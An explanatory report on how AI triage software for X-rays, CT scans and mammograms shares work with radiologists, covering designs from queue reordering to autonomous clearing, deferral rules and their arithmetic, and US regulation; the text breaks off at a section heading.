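# Shared control in AI triage of medical images: when software assists clinicians and when it replaces them

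## How medical images are read and what triage software changes

Triage software for medical images gives each X-ray or scan a score that determines when a person reads the image, who reads it, or whether anyone reads it at all. Most such software uses deep learning, in which a program learns the visual signs of disease from large numbers of labelled examples. Breast-screening services already use AI in Hungary, the Danish capital region and some clinics in the United States, according to the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026). In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a product that can report a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as normal without a radiologist reading it. Shared control means any arrangement in which software and clinicians each determine part of the result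 for a patient or a caseload. Clinicians, companies and regulators disagree about the point at which software in such an arrangement stops assisting clinicians and starts replacing them.

### From the scanner to the signed report

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department confused after a fall. A doctor orders a CT scan of the head, which builds cross-sections from X-rays, to look for bleeding inside the skull. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's digital archive, and the examination appears on the radiologists' reading list alongside the department's other scans. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the process from order to follow-up into nine stages. The sixth stage, between the scan and its interpretation, consists of assigning a radiologist and sorting the reading list.

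At Geneva University Hospitals, a radiology resident (a doctor in specialist training) is on duty day and night and writes a preliminary report on each CT scan. A board-certified radiologist then checks the report and validates it as the final one (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*). At the Australian hospital in *CT Utilisation in Emergency Department (ED) Assessment of Patients With Suspected Polytrauma*, the consultant's final report followed the preliminary one almost immediately in working hours, but up to 18 hours later at night.

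Much of the delay before a report is time the image spends waiting to be read. For emergency chest X-rays, *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (2026) gives a median time of 10.6 seconds for the software's result and 3.3 hours for the radiologist's report. The 3.3 hours includes overnight waits and backlogs.

Breast screening is less urgent because the women have come for a routine check. The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England allows two weeks between the visit and the result. Its guidance requires double reading, in which two readers judge the same mammograms. A service can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, although paperwork sometimes reveals it. When the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates, deciding whether the woman returns to routine screening or is recalled for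 further tests. Some services also arbitrate when both readers have seen something abnormal, to limit recalls.

BreastScreen Norway uses a finer scale. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, explain that two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 or more from either sends the examination to a consensus meeting. In 2024 the programme discussed 7.2% of examinations at these meetings, recalled 3.2% of the women and found cancer in 0.63%. The median reading took 25 seconds.

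A second reader finds cancers that the first one missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), which covered 99,013 screening examinations, the first radiologist's recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers and the second's to 82 more, raising detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. The second reader also added 530 false alarms, between six and seven for each extra cancer. Health systems weigh this trade-off differently, with two readers and an arbiter standard in Europe and single reading the norm in the US, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

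Double reading also makes screening an obvious place to try software, because a screening programme can drop one of the two readings and still have a person look at every image. The Geneva emergency department has no spare reading to drop, because its second doctor checks the first doctor's report instead of judging the scan independently.

### From image to score, and from score to action

A computer stores a mammogram as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. For about thirty years, radiologists have had computer-aided detection programs that search this grid for features engineers defined by hand, such as the shape, size or texture of a lump. Deep learning does not use these hand-made definitions, as Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies.

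Software that reads images usually relies on a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the pixel grid. Each filter multiplies neighbouring brightness values by a set of weights and adds up the products, so that the total is high wherever a certain pattern occurs. The first layers of filters typically respond to edges and spots, later layers respond to combinations of these, and the last layer combines the results into a single score. To set the weights, developers train the network on images with known diagnoses. An algorithm measures how far each score is from the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights, and the network applies the same arithmetic to new patients' images.

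Transpara, a commercial product for mammograms, computes a raw score from 0 to 98 for each examination and converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) note in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* that the manufacturer calibrates the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each number. A 10 therefore places an examination among the most suspicious tenth, but the score is not a diagnosis or a probability of cancer. If 0.6% of the women have cancer, only about 6% of those who score 10 would have it, even if every woman with cancer scored 10.

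How an image is handled depends on whether its score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The same product can be used with quite different thresholds. Linköping University Hospital in Sweden assigns two readers to examinations that score 8, 9 or 10, which make up about 30% of the total. Lyth and colleagues note that the Swedish MASAI trial reserved two readers for a score of 10. A threshold is also specific to one version of the software. Brady and colleagues cite a breast-screening product whose update changed the recall rate so much that its users had to set the threshold again.

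Triage software can act on the score in three ways. The mildest is reordering, which moves suspicious images up the reading list while a person still reads every one. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) describes a radiologist with such software reading all flagged examinations before any unflagged one, with emergencies still interrupting the list. The University of Chicago's hospital used a product of this type for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, found that patients with clots waited an average of 22 minutes less for a first report during working hours. Waits did not clearly change at nights and weekends, when examinations arrived less often.

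Routing changes how many readers an image gets, or which ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a trial that randomised 105,934 women. The trial compared ordinary double reading with a system in which software sent each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious findings.

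Clearing gives the software the most control, since it reports an image as normal and no person reads it. Vara's product does this for mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read every other examination, MedTech Dive reports. A monitoring system sets the threshold for each site and checks for changes in the mammography equipment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The commercial argument for clearing is that most screening mammograms are normal, around 97% by Vara's count.

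### Measuring accuracy: a worked case

Because most images are normal, accuracy figures are also easy to misread. In a hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 women, 60 have cancer. Software labels 6,000 of the women low-risk, and 2 of those have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled low-risk | 2 | 5,998 | 6,000 |
| Not labelled low-risk | 58 | 3,942 | 4,000 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

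Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, here 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the test flags, here 58 of 60, or 96.7%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test does not flag, here 5,998 of 9,940, or 60.3%. Negative predictive value is the share of people with a reassuring label who are free of disease, here 5,998 of 6,000, or 99.97%.

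Recall is a separate matter, because a label by itself calls nobody back. If radiologists went on to read the 4,000 remaining examinations and asked 320 women to return, the recall rate would be 320 in 10,000, or 3.2%. (In machine learning "recall" is another word for sensitivity; here it keeps its screening sense.)

The low-risk label is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, but the 2 women it wrongly clears account for 3.3% of all the cancers. A high negative predictive value is easy to reach at this prevalence, because 99.4% of the women have no cancer. If the programme labelled 6,000 women low-risk at random, the label would still be right 99.4% of the time, but it would cover 36 cancers on average instead of 2. Compared with random labelling, the software raises the negative predictive value by little more than half a percentage point, while it raises sensitivity from 40% to 96.7%. Anyone judging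 software that clears images needs to know its sensitivity at least as much as its negative predictive value.

The same arithmetic means that a predictive value measured in one setting may not hold in another. For a condition that 15.4% of patients have, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would give a false low-risk label about once in 100 rather than 3 times in 10,000. Bleeding was that common in the Geneva scans, where Pedrini and colleagues ran a commercial triage product without showing doctors its results. They rate its negative predictive value of 97% as excellent, but its sensitivity was 84%, as it missed 53 of 331 bleeds while the residents missed 12.

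*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that closely resembles the invented programme. In this retrospective analysis of 30,724 screening examinations, sending only high-risk images to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The 2.7% excludes cancers that the original readers overlooked. Those appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, so a full count of what a system misses takes about two years.

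Whether the 2 women in the invented case come to harm depends on what the label triggers. If the software reorders the queue, a radiologist still reads their mammograms, but later. If it routes the mammograms to a single reader, one person can spot the cancer instead of two. If it clears them, nobody reads them, and the cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or the next screening round. Double reading might also have missed one or both cancers, so the fair comparison is with the cancers readers actually find, not all 60.

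### Three meanings of replacement

People who say that software will replace radiologists may mean that it will replace one reading of an image, every human reading of an image, or a job. For example, a programme with double reading replaces one reading when it gives the second reader's place to software and keeps the first reader. A human stays in the loop, meaning that a person must act on each case before the result takes effect. Clearing replaces every human reading. At most, a human is then on the loop, supervising the system and able to stop it without acting on each case.

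Halving the number of mammogram readings can save only a small share of radiologists' total work. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms in Norway took 6.5 full-time years of radiologists' work in 2024, out of 70.7 positions at the country's breast centres. Giving one of the two readings to software would cut this from 9% of the radiologists' total work to 4.5%. Even software that read every mammogram alone would free only the 9%, since the same doctors also assess recalled women and examine patients with symptoms. If recall rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 full-time years, more than the 3.3 saved by giving one reading to software. These estimates allow one minute per reading, well above the measured median, so the true saving may be smaller.

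Staffing is therefore a poor guide to who controls a result. A radiology department can keep all its staff while some of its patients get a report that no doctor has considered, and opinions differ on such cases. One view is that a clinician must answer for every image. Brady and colleagues took a position close to this, expecting even declarations of normality to need "human co-supervision for some time". Another view is that software may decide defined cases alone, such as clearly normal mammograms, where evidence shows that this is safe and someone continues to monitor its performance. A third is that a clinician's signature is not enough, because a person can sign a report without the time, information or independence to change it.

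## Ways to divide a caseload between software and readers

Hospitals can give the same triage software very different amounts of control. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies of software in breast screening. Five used the same version of Transpara. Across those five studies, the software marked suspicious areas for two radiologists, replaced a second reader, chose between one reader and two, and reported low-scoring mammograms as normal.

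### Seven designs

| Design | What a reader sees first | If no person acts | Who can override the software | Readings that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | A list with flagged images at the top | The image stays unread | The reader, on every image | None |
| Marks or scores during reading | The image together with the software's marks | The image stays unreported | The reader, on every image | None |
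| Software as second reader | The image alone | The image waits for its first reader | The arbiter, when reader and software differ | The second human reading of most images |
| Routing to one or two readers | An image whose score has already fixed the number of readers | The image stays unreported | The assigned reader or readers | The second reading of lower-scoring images |
| Safety-net alert | The image alone, then an alert if the reader calls a high-scoring image normal | The examination stays open, if the alert blocks the report | The reader, by rejecting the alert | None |
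| Clearing | Nothing, for cleared images | The normal result goes out | Nobody, before the result takes effect | Every reading of cleared images |
| Deferral | Only the images that the software hands over | The software's result stands, except for deferred images, which wait | The reader, on deferred images only | Every reading of the other images |

Software can reorder a reading list because it finishes long before a reader starts. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. The software's result was ready about 18 minutes after the visit, while the first human reading came after about two days. Reordering also gives readers a hint, because they know the software found something suspicious in the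 case at the top of the list.

Software can give radiologists an explicit hint by marking the image. In two of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, radiologists saw marks and scores during their ordinary reading but were not required to act on any score. One of these studies was at a Spanish hospital with double reading, where two radiologists read each case and both could see the same marks. This design keeps both readings but makes them less independent, because a single software error can mislead both radiologists.

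When software acts as second reader, a radiologist first judges the mammogram without seeing the software's result. Disagreements go to arbitration, as in ordinary double reading. Kelly and colleagues simulated this arrangement on the past mammograms of 115,973 women. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4% rather than by half, because a second person still read the images the software could not process. Arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408, but total reading time fell by 32.1%.

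Another way to handle disagreement between the radiologist and the software is to skip arbitration and recall the patient if either result is positive. In a German simulation included in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, this produced a recall rate of 25.5%, against 13.4% for ordinary double reading at the same centre, which sees unusually many difficult cases. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which a second person reads the case if the software and the first reader disagree, and the case continues as ordinary double reading. The software's result can count whenever it matches the first reader's, or only when both are negative.

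The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, simulated both versions in Aberdeen. Counting the software's reading whenever it matched the human reader's cut the reading workload by 44% at one threshold. Counting it only when both readings were negative cut the workload by 37% at a different threshold. The study calls these workflows "triage" and "triage negatives", although a person reads every image in both. Sossavi and colleagues use "triage" for designs that include clearing, so a hospital cannot tell from the label alone whether a person will read every image.

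Routing fixes the number of readers before anyone looks at the images. In the MASAI trial, exams scored 1 to 7 went to one radiologist without marks, those scored 8 or 9 went to one radiologist with marks, and those scored 10 went to two radiologists with marks. A radiologist could still ask for a consensus discussion. By default, the trial also recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless a radiologist identified an obvious false alarm. Routing can also select readers by experience. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarises a field study in which radiologists at nine hospitals and clinics in Denmark and Kenya imagined software that sent positive findings to senior colleagues and normal images to junior ones for checking.

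A safety-net alert shows readers the software's marks after they have judged an image, rather than before. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, in which radiologists first read each image unaided. If they called an image normal that the software rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the region in question, and they accepted or rejected it. In GEMINI, the software's check came later, after both readers and any arbiter had finished. The software flagged 1,345 of 10,889 examinations that routine reading had passed as normal. Arbiters reviewed the flagged examinations and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. That is about 122 extra reviews for each cancer found, though most took no more than 30 seconds.

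Clearing removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from the reading list in the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, and one or two radiologists read the rest. In three of the simulations, the software also recalled the highest-scoring women without a reader. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes a related German study in which the software also generated the structured report for each mammogram it classed as very likely normal. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* covers a prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women that compared double reading with a strategy in which radiologists did not read low-risk examinations. Software can also label examinations "normal" without clearing them. PRAIM's software gave 56.7% of examinations in the reading list that label, and radiologists still read them.

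### What a specification has to fix

A design's name leaves most of the important choices open. A full specification settles at least these points:

- which patients and images the software covers, which it excludes, and who reads the excluded ones;
- the threshold, the software version it belongs to, and the data behind it;
- the order of display, meaning what each reader sees before and after forming a judgement;
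- the default action when a reader does not respond or the software returns no score;
- who can override a result, at what stage, and how the service logs the reason;
- a stop rule, meaning the recall rate, detection rate or technical fault at which ordinary reading resumes;
- who may change the threshold, and on what evidence.

The number of examinations that software will not read is easy to underestimate. In the GEMINI study, the software's criteria ruled out 10.4% of the examinations that reached it. Another 4,992 women's images, 29.1% of the total, never reached it because old code ended the computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Two people read every mammogram, so no woman went without a reading. A service that had already given up second readers would have had to find some at short notice.

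A threshold can be wrong from the first day of use. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using mammograms from 2016 and switched the software on in 2023. It marked 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers marked 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software was running silently, so it caused no needless recalls. A live service would have had to arbitrate the extra cases for two weeks or have a rule for switching the software off.

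That stop rule is hard to write. The whole London deployment included 73 cancers among 9,266 examinations, and the figures varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues single out drift (a change in the software's performance as scanners, sites or patients change) as difficult to detect. A recall rate of 12% can be noticed within days, but a fall in the number of cancers found could take months to separate from chance, so a stop rule that relies only on that number would react late.

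Who sets the threshold also matters. Before GEMINI began, the manufacturer advised recalibrating the software, but the team lacked the time and governance approval to do so and used thresholds from older data at the same site. Most studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues used the manufacturer's default threshold or set one beforehand on separate data. A Turkish study instead chose its threshold using the same mammograms on which it then measured performance, which tends to make performance look better than it is.

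Programs also differ in when readers see the software's results and in what is logged. In GEMINI, readers did not see the results until routine reading was over. In PRAIM, each radiologist chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with software support, and those who did not use it saw no software results. GEMINI's arbiters recorded why they rejected the software's flags. In 53.6% of these cases earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in 30.2% the marked region looked benign. A screening service can use such a log to see where false alarms come from. Automating one would have been difficult in England, where Kelly and colleagues found that the screening computer system could not import the software's results automatically and required a reason for each recall, which the software does not supply.

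### When to send a case to a reader

In most of these designs somebody chooses the threshold to reach a target. One Swedish simulation cleared images with scores up to 3 because that would remove about half the reading. A deferral rule derives the threshold from the errors of both parties and the cost of each error. It sends an image to a reader when

reader's expected loss + cost of the reading < software's expected loss.

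Expected loss is the probability of each possible error multiplied by its cost, added up. As an invented example, let a missed cancer cost 1,000, a false recall 5 and one reading 1. The reader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, so she misses 20% of cancers and recalls 3% of healthy women. Write p for the probability that this particular woman has cancer, given the software's score. The two options then cost

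- if the software clears the image: 1,000p;
- if the reader judges it: 0.20 × 1,000p + 0.03 × 5 × (1 − p) + 1, which simplifies to 1.15 + 199.85p.

The two are equal when 800.15p = 1.15, or p = 0.0014. Below a cancer risk of about 1.4 per 1,000, clearing has the lower expected loss, and above it the reader is worth her time. The result depends heavily on the numbers that went in:

| Change to the example | Clear below this risk, per 1,000 |
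|---|---|
| No change | 1.4 |
| A missed cancer costs 2,000 | 0.7 |
| A false recall costs 50 | 3.1 |
| A reading costs 2 | 2.7 |
| The reader finds only half of the cancers in such images | 2.3 |

Counting a missed cancer as twice as bad halves the threshold. Nothing in a mammogram determines whether a missed cancer is 1,000 or 2,000 times as bad as using a radiologist's time for one reading, so whoever sets the threshold makes a value judgement, even if the figure is a manufacturer's default. A service can make this judgement without stating it. If it clears everything below a risk of 3 per 1,000, it treats a missed cancer as less bad, or a reading or false recall as worse, than in the example.

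The last row of the table concerns how a radiologist's sensitivity varies between images. A radiologist who finds 80% of all cancers may find far fewer of those in low-scoring images, because they may be faint or unusual. The rule therefore has to use her accuracy on images like the one being triaged, rather than her overall sensitivity.

The same comparison gives an upper threshold, above which recalling a woman without a reader has a lower expected loss than asking the reader. The expected loss from automatic recall is 5 × (1 − p), which puts the threshold at a risk of about 19 per 1,000. Few services would accept automatic recall at that level, since about 98% of women at exactly that risk would be healthy. The threshold is this low because a false recall counts as a loss of only 5. If it counted as 50, the threshold would rise to about 190 per 1,000.

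The rule requires a probability, but a score such as Transpara's only ranks images. A service therefore has to calibrate the score by grouping past images with similar scores and counting how many turned out to be cancer. At a risk of 1.4 per 1,000, a group of 10,000 images would contain about 14 cancers, and chance alone could easily make it 8 or 20. The rule also applies to each image separately. The low-risk group in the earlier invented programme had 2 cancers among 6,000 women, or 0.3 per 1,000, which is well below the threshold, but the riskiest images in that group could still be above it, and under this rule those should go to a reader.

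### Learning the rule from past cases

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea of a classifier that can decline to answer back to work by Chow in 1957. In the simplest version, the software hands over a case whenever its result is uncertain, regardless of who will read it. A recent Dutch strategy for mammograms works this way. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the software made recall decisions only when it was confident, and two radiologists read everything else. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the 15,522 women and tested them on the other half. The software's uncertainty is a poor reason to defer, though, if the reader is just as likely to be wrong.

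*MAMMO* (Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar, 2018) took the reader's errors into account. Its diagnostic network examines the four standard mammogram views and estimates the presence of cancer, along with features a radiologist would note, such as breast density. A triage network then uses these estimates and information such as the patient's age to predict whether the diagnosis is right. The developers searched for the version that sent the fewest patients to a radiologist while ensuring that the combined system had no higher rates of missed cancers or false alarms than radiologists reading every patient's mammograms.

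This form of the problem limits missed cancers to the level radiologists currently achieve, instead of assigning a penalty to each one. The results below are for 1,000 test patients, 156 of whom had cancer.

| Who decides | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read all 1,000 | 120 | 42 |
| Software reads all 1,000 | 61 | 33 |
| Software reads 428 chosen at random | 93 | 45 |
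| Software reads 428 chosen by MAMMO | 120 | 41 |

On its own, the software missed 95 of the 156 cancers. It could still handle 428 patients without reducing the total number of cancers found, because the triage network selected patients for whom the software was likely to be right. The 43% reduction in the radiologists' caseload does not carry over to a screening programme. Most of these women had already been recalled from screening, others had a family history of breast cancer, and about one in six had the disease, compared with about one in 160 in screening. The comparison also used radiologists' recorded decisions, so none of them had worked with the system.

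MAMMO trained its diagnostic network before its triage network. Learning to defer, a line of research that began with Madras and colleagues in 2018, trains both parts together so that the diagnostic part can concentrate on cases that readers handle poorly. Mou and colleagues give the standard rule, which is that the software defers when the reader is at least as likely to be right about the image as the software's most probable answer.

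A network can't learn that rule directly from its error count, because it learns through small adjustments to its weights, and a small adjustment usually leaves the number of wrong decisions unchanged. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute for the error count that treats "defer" as one more possible answer beside the diagnoses. For each training image, the algorithm raises the score of the correct diagnosis, and it raises the score for "defer" only if the human expert got that image right. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every diagnosis. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best solution to the substitute problem is also the best solution to the original one.

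The standard rule counts every error equally, which suits few medical tasks. With the reader from the earlier example, it would clear every image with a cancer risk below about 36 per 1,000, because the answer "no cancer" would be right more often than she is on those images. That is 25 times the threshold that the example's costs produced. Anyone who applies learning to defer to screening therefore has to put the costs back into the rule, and choosing them requires a value judgement.

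Hospitals also usually cannot retrain a commercial product. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC, a system that leaves the product unchanged, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). For each of a set of past patients, CoDoC needs the software's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. It uses these to estimate how often the clinician and the software are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity, and CoDoC defers to the clinician at every score where the weighted estimate favours the clinician.

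Because cancers are rare, many different thresholds can fit past cases equally well but perform differently on new patients. CoDoC chooses among them by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing made almost no difference when there was plenty of data, but it did better than a direct search for thresholds on a small American dataset.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, counting cancers found up to 39 months after screening:

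| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with deferral to double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with deferral to double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last arrangement cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The analysis understates the problem of false alarms at the setting for sensitivity. That setting's specificity counted as no worse than double reading's because the study allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, but each point lost means about 10 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

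Tests of CoDoC also found cases where deferring to radiologists added almost nothing. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial products. Deferral didn't help the other two, which were already much more accurate than the radiologists. To check whether a better rule might help, the researchers allowed deferral in up to ten separate bands of scores and trained on the test cases, which gives an unfair advantage. Deferral still added almost nothing. A hospital with suitable past cases could run the same check before it reorganises how its images are read.

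### What deferral needs that clinics often lack

MAMMO, standard learning to defer and CoDoC all assume that a reader performs the same whatever share of the cases she receives. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) question this assumption, because people who know that software has handled the easy cases may change how hard they look or how strongly they expect to find something. They measure how often people are right when shown each level of the software's estimate, then use the results to calculate which cases to automate and what to show people about the rest.

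An experiment tested this approach on fact-checking. Each of 1,501 members of the public judged whether 30 statements were true or false, after seeing OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. People gave too little weight to the confident estimates, and spent about 40% less time on a statement rated certainly true than on one rated 50–50. Under the best policy, the software alone judged every statement with an estimated probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people judged the rest.

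| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the software's estimate | 67.3% |
| Software decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 73.5% |
| Software decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.8% |
| Software decides confident cases; people decide the rest with the estimate | 75.1% |

In a second experiment, the results for every policy tested were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Dividing the cases helped, but showing people the estimate for the uncertain ones added almost nothing. The advantage of dividing cases may not last. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division would be only negligibly better than full automation.

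These percentages are weak evidence about mammograms, because the participants were not specialists, true statements (65% of the total) were far more common than cancers are in screening, and every error counted the same. The experiment does give a hospital a reason to measure its readers' performance under the new division of work, since their earlier results may no longer apply.

A reader's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the reader in the earlier example lost the same 11 points, the threshold for clearing would rise from 1.4 to 2.1 per 1,000, and the software would clear some images in the late morning that it would have sent to her earlier. Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to such changes by tracking whether the reader's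 recent answers were right. They tested it on simulated readers, with tasks that included chest X-rays. In screening, the system would have too little feedback, because a radiologist who misses a cancer may not learn of it until the next screening round.

Even without daily changes, few clinics have enough data on individual readers. Someone who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year would see about 30 cancers at the usual prevalence. If she found 24 of them, her true sensitivity could be between roughly 60% and 90%. Across that range, the threshold in the example moves from 1.3 to 1.9 per 1,000. Research datasets have similar gaps. One collection of microscope images in *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) has labels from 79 professional annotators, but only eight of them labelled every image. Standard training methods for several experts require an answer from each expert on every case. *Budgeted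 Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of answers needed by choosing which experts to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a changing roster, but one of its tests uses small everyday photographs and simulates experts with different strengths by adding artificial errors.

Setting one rule from several readers' pooled decisions may be good enough in some places. In the British data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader, including those whose decisions were not used to set the rule. That result supports a shared rule for a service whose readers resemble one another, but not for a small hospital where one radiologist reads far more breast images than her colleagues.

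Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, point out that software can be accurate on average but unreliable for a particular age group, sex or ethnic group, so a rule based on averages may leave the software with cases that a clinician should read. An earlier remedy required each patient's group at the time of the decision. Their system uses group labels only during training, and it can combine the clinician's opinion with the software's output as well as choose between them. Training requires labels from several readers for each image, along with the patient's group, and ordinary hospital archives seldom hold both.

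Once clearing or deferral begins, the missing data become harder to collect. Radiologists never see the images that the software keeps, so the hospital cannot learn whether they would have done better on them, and the software's misses are discovered only when cancers appear later. A service could keep sending readers a random sample of the images it would otherwise clear. But 10,000 images at the example's threshold would contain only 14 cancers on average, so the check would take up some of the reading time the software was meant to save.

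## How regulators and payers define assistance and autonomy

A hospital that has chosen a design still needs to know whether it is legal and whether anyone will pay for it. Official definitions of assistance and autonomy differ because they serve different purposes. American device law classifies software mainly by what the manufacturer intends it to do, while American billing codes classify it by its output. The European Union classifies devices by how much harm a wrong decision could cause, and British radiation law requires an evaluation of every X-ray.

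### The American class for triage software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a class for triage software in February 2018 at one company's request, and an order by the FDA (2020) added it to the federal regulations. The eCFR, the online edition of those regulations, defines the class as software that analyses images and notifies chosen clinicians when a time-sensitive one is ready for review. The software does not point to a location in the image or remove cases from the reading queue, and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases". Reordering fits this definition, but clearing does not because it takes images out of the queue. Routing is also excluded if it drops a reading the patient would ordinarily have had.

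Triage software belongs to class II, the middle of three risk classes. A manufacturer normally needs clearance through a procedure called 510(k), in which it shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. It must also meet special controls written for that type of device. For triage software, the manufacturer has to:

- describe the algorithm, its limitations and its effect on clinical practice or patient care;
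- test whether the product makes triage effective, for example by shortening the time to review of prioritised images, under a protocol fixed in advance;
- include enough cases from important groups of patients and types of image to estimate performance in each;
- measure the software's performance on its own;
- state in the labelling which patients, users and scanners the product is for, and when it may fail.

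The output cannot serve as a diagnosis because these tests require the manufacturer to show that triage works, but not that a doctor who relies on a flag reaches the right conclusion. The FDA's *Product Classification* excludes any information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". A radiologist who sees a flag on a head scan knows that the software found it suspicious, but not where to look. A missing flag is even less informative, because a doctor who treated unflagged scans as normal would miss every bleed that the software missed, and it missed some in Geneva.

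Software that does more than triage falls into a different class and needs different evidence. Software that marks suspicious areas must improve readers' performance in tests, and under the eCFR definition it does not replace a radiologist's review. Software that also characterises what it finds, such as a fracture or a lesion, must improve the performance of readers with the same training and experience as its intended users. It also does not replace "a complete clinician's review". Software in all three classes is therefore meant to be used with a clinician who reads the image.

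A manufacturer cannot avoid these rules by presenting an image-reading product as advice. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, quotes the researcher Bill Lotter, who explains that software analysing images directly still counts as a medical device under the FDA's decision-support guidance, updated in January 2026. The guidance does leave room for an unregulated program that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation for her to review. Such a program works from the radiologist's account of the image, though it might make the same recommendation as software that analyses the image directly.

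The FDA allows autonomous software for other uses, notably IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. A company that wanted its software to clear X-rays as normal without a clinician would need the FDA to create a new device class or grant full premarket approval, based on evidence for that use.

### Mammograms and the interpreting physician

Mammography faces a further barrier because the federal statute in the U.S. Code requires a certified physician to interpret mammograms and sign a written report of each examination. The eCFR's *Quality standards* require the report to name that physician and give an overall assessment, such as "Negative". If software issued a normal result without a physician, the clinic would have no one to name. The FDA could not solve this by authorising the product, because only Congress can change the statute.

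The regulations also specify who may interpret mammograms. A new interpreting physician needs a state medical licence, either specialist certification or at least three months' training in mammography, and 60 hours of education. She must usually have read 240 examinations under supervision within six months. After that, she has to read at least 960 every 24 months. If software cleared 60% of the examinations of a radiologist who now reads 1,000 a year, she would read only 800 in two years and lose her qualification. If Congress allowed clearing, it would also have to consider how radiologists in small practices could read enough examinations to stay qualified.

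These provisions specify whose name goes on the report, but not how the physician forms her opinion. They allow her to see a software score before she looks at the mammogram, and they set no minimum reading time.

### The FDA's refusal to exempt radiology software

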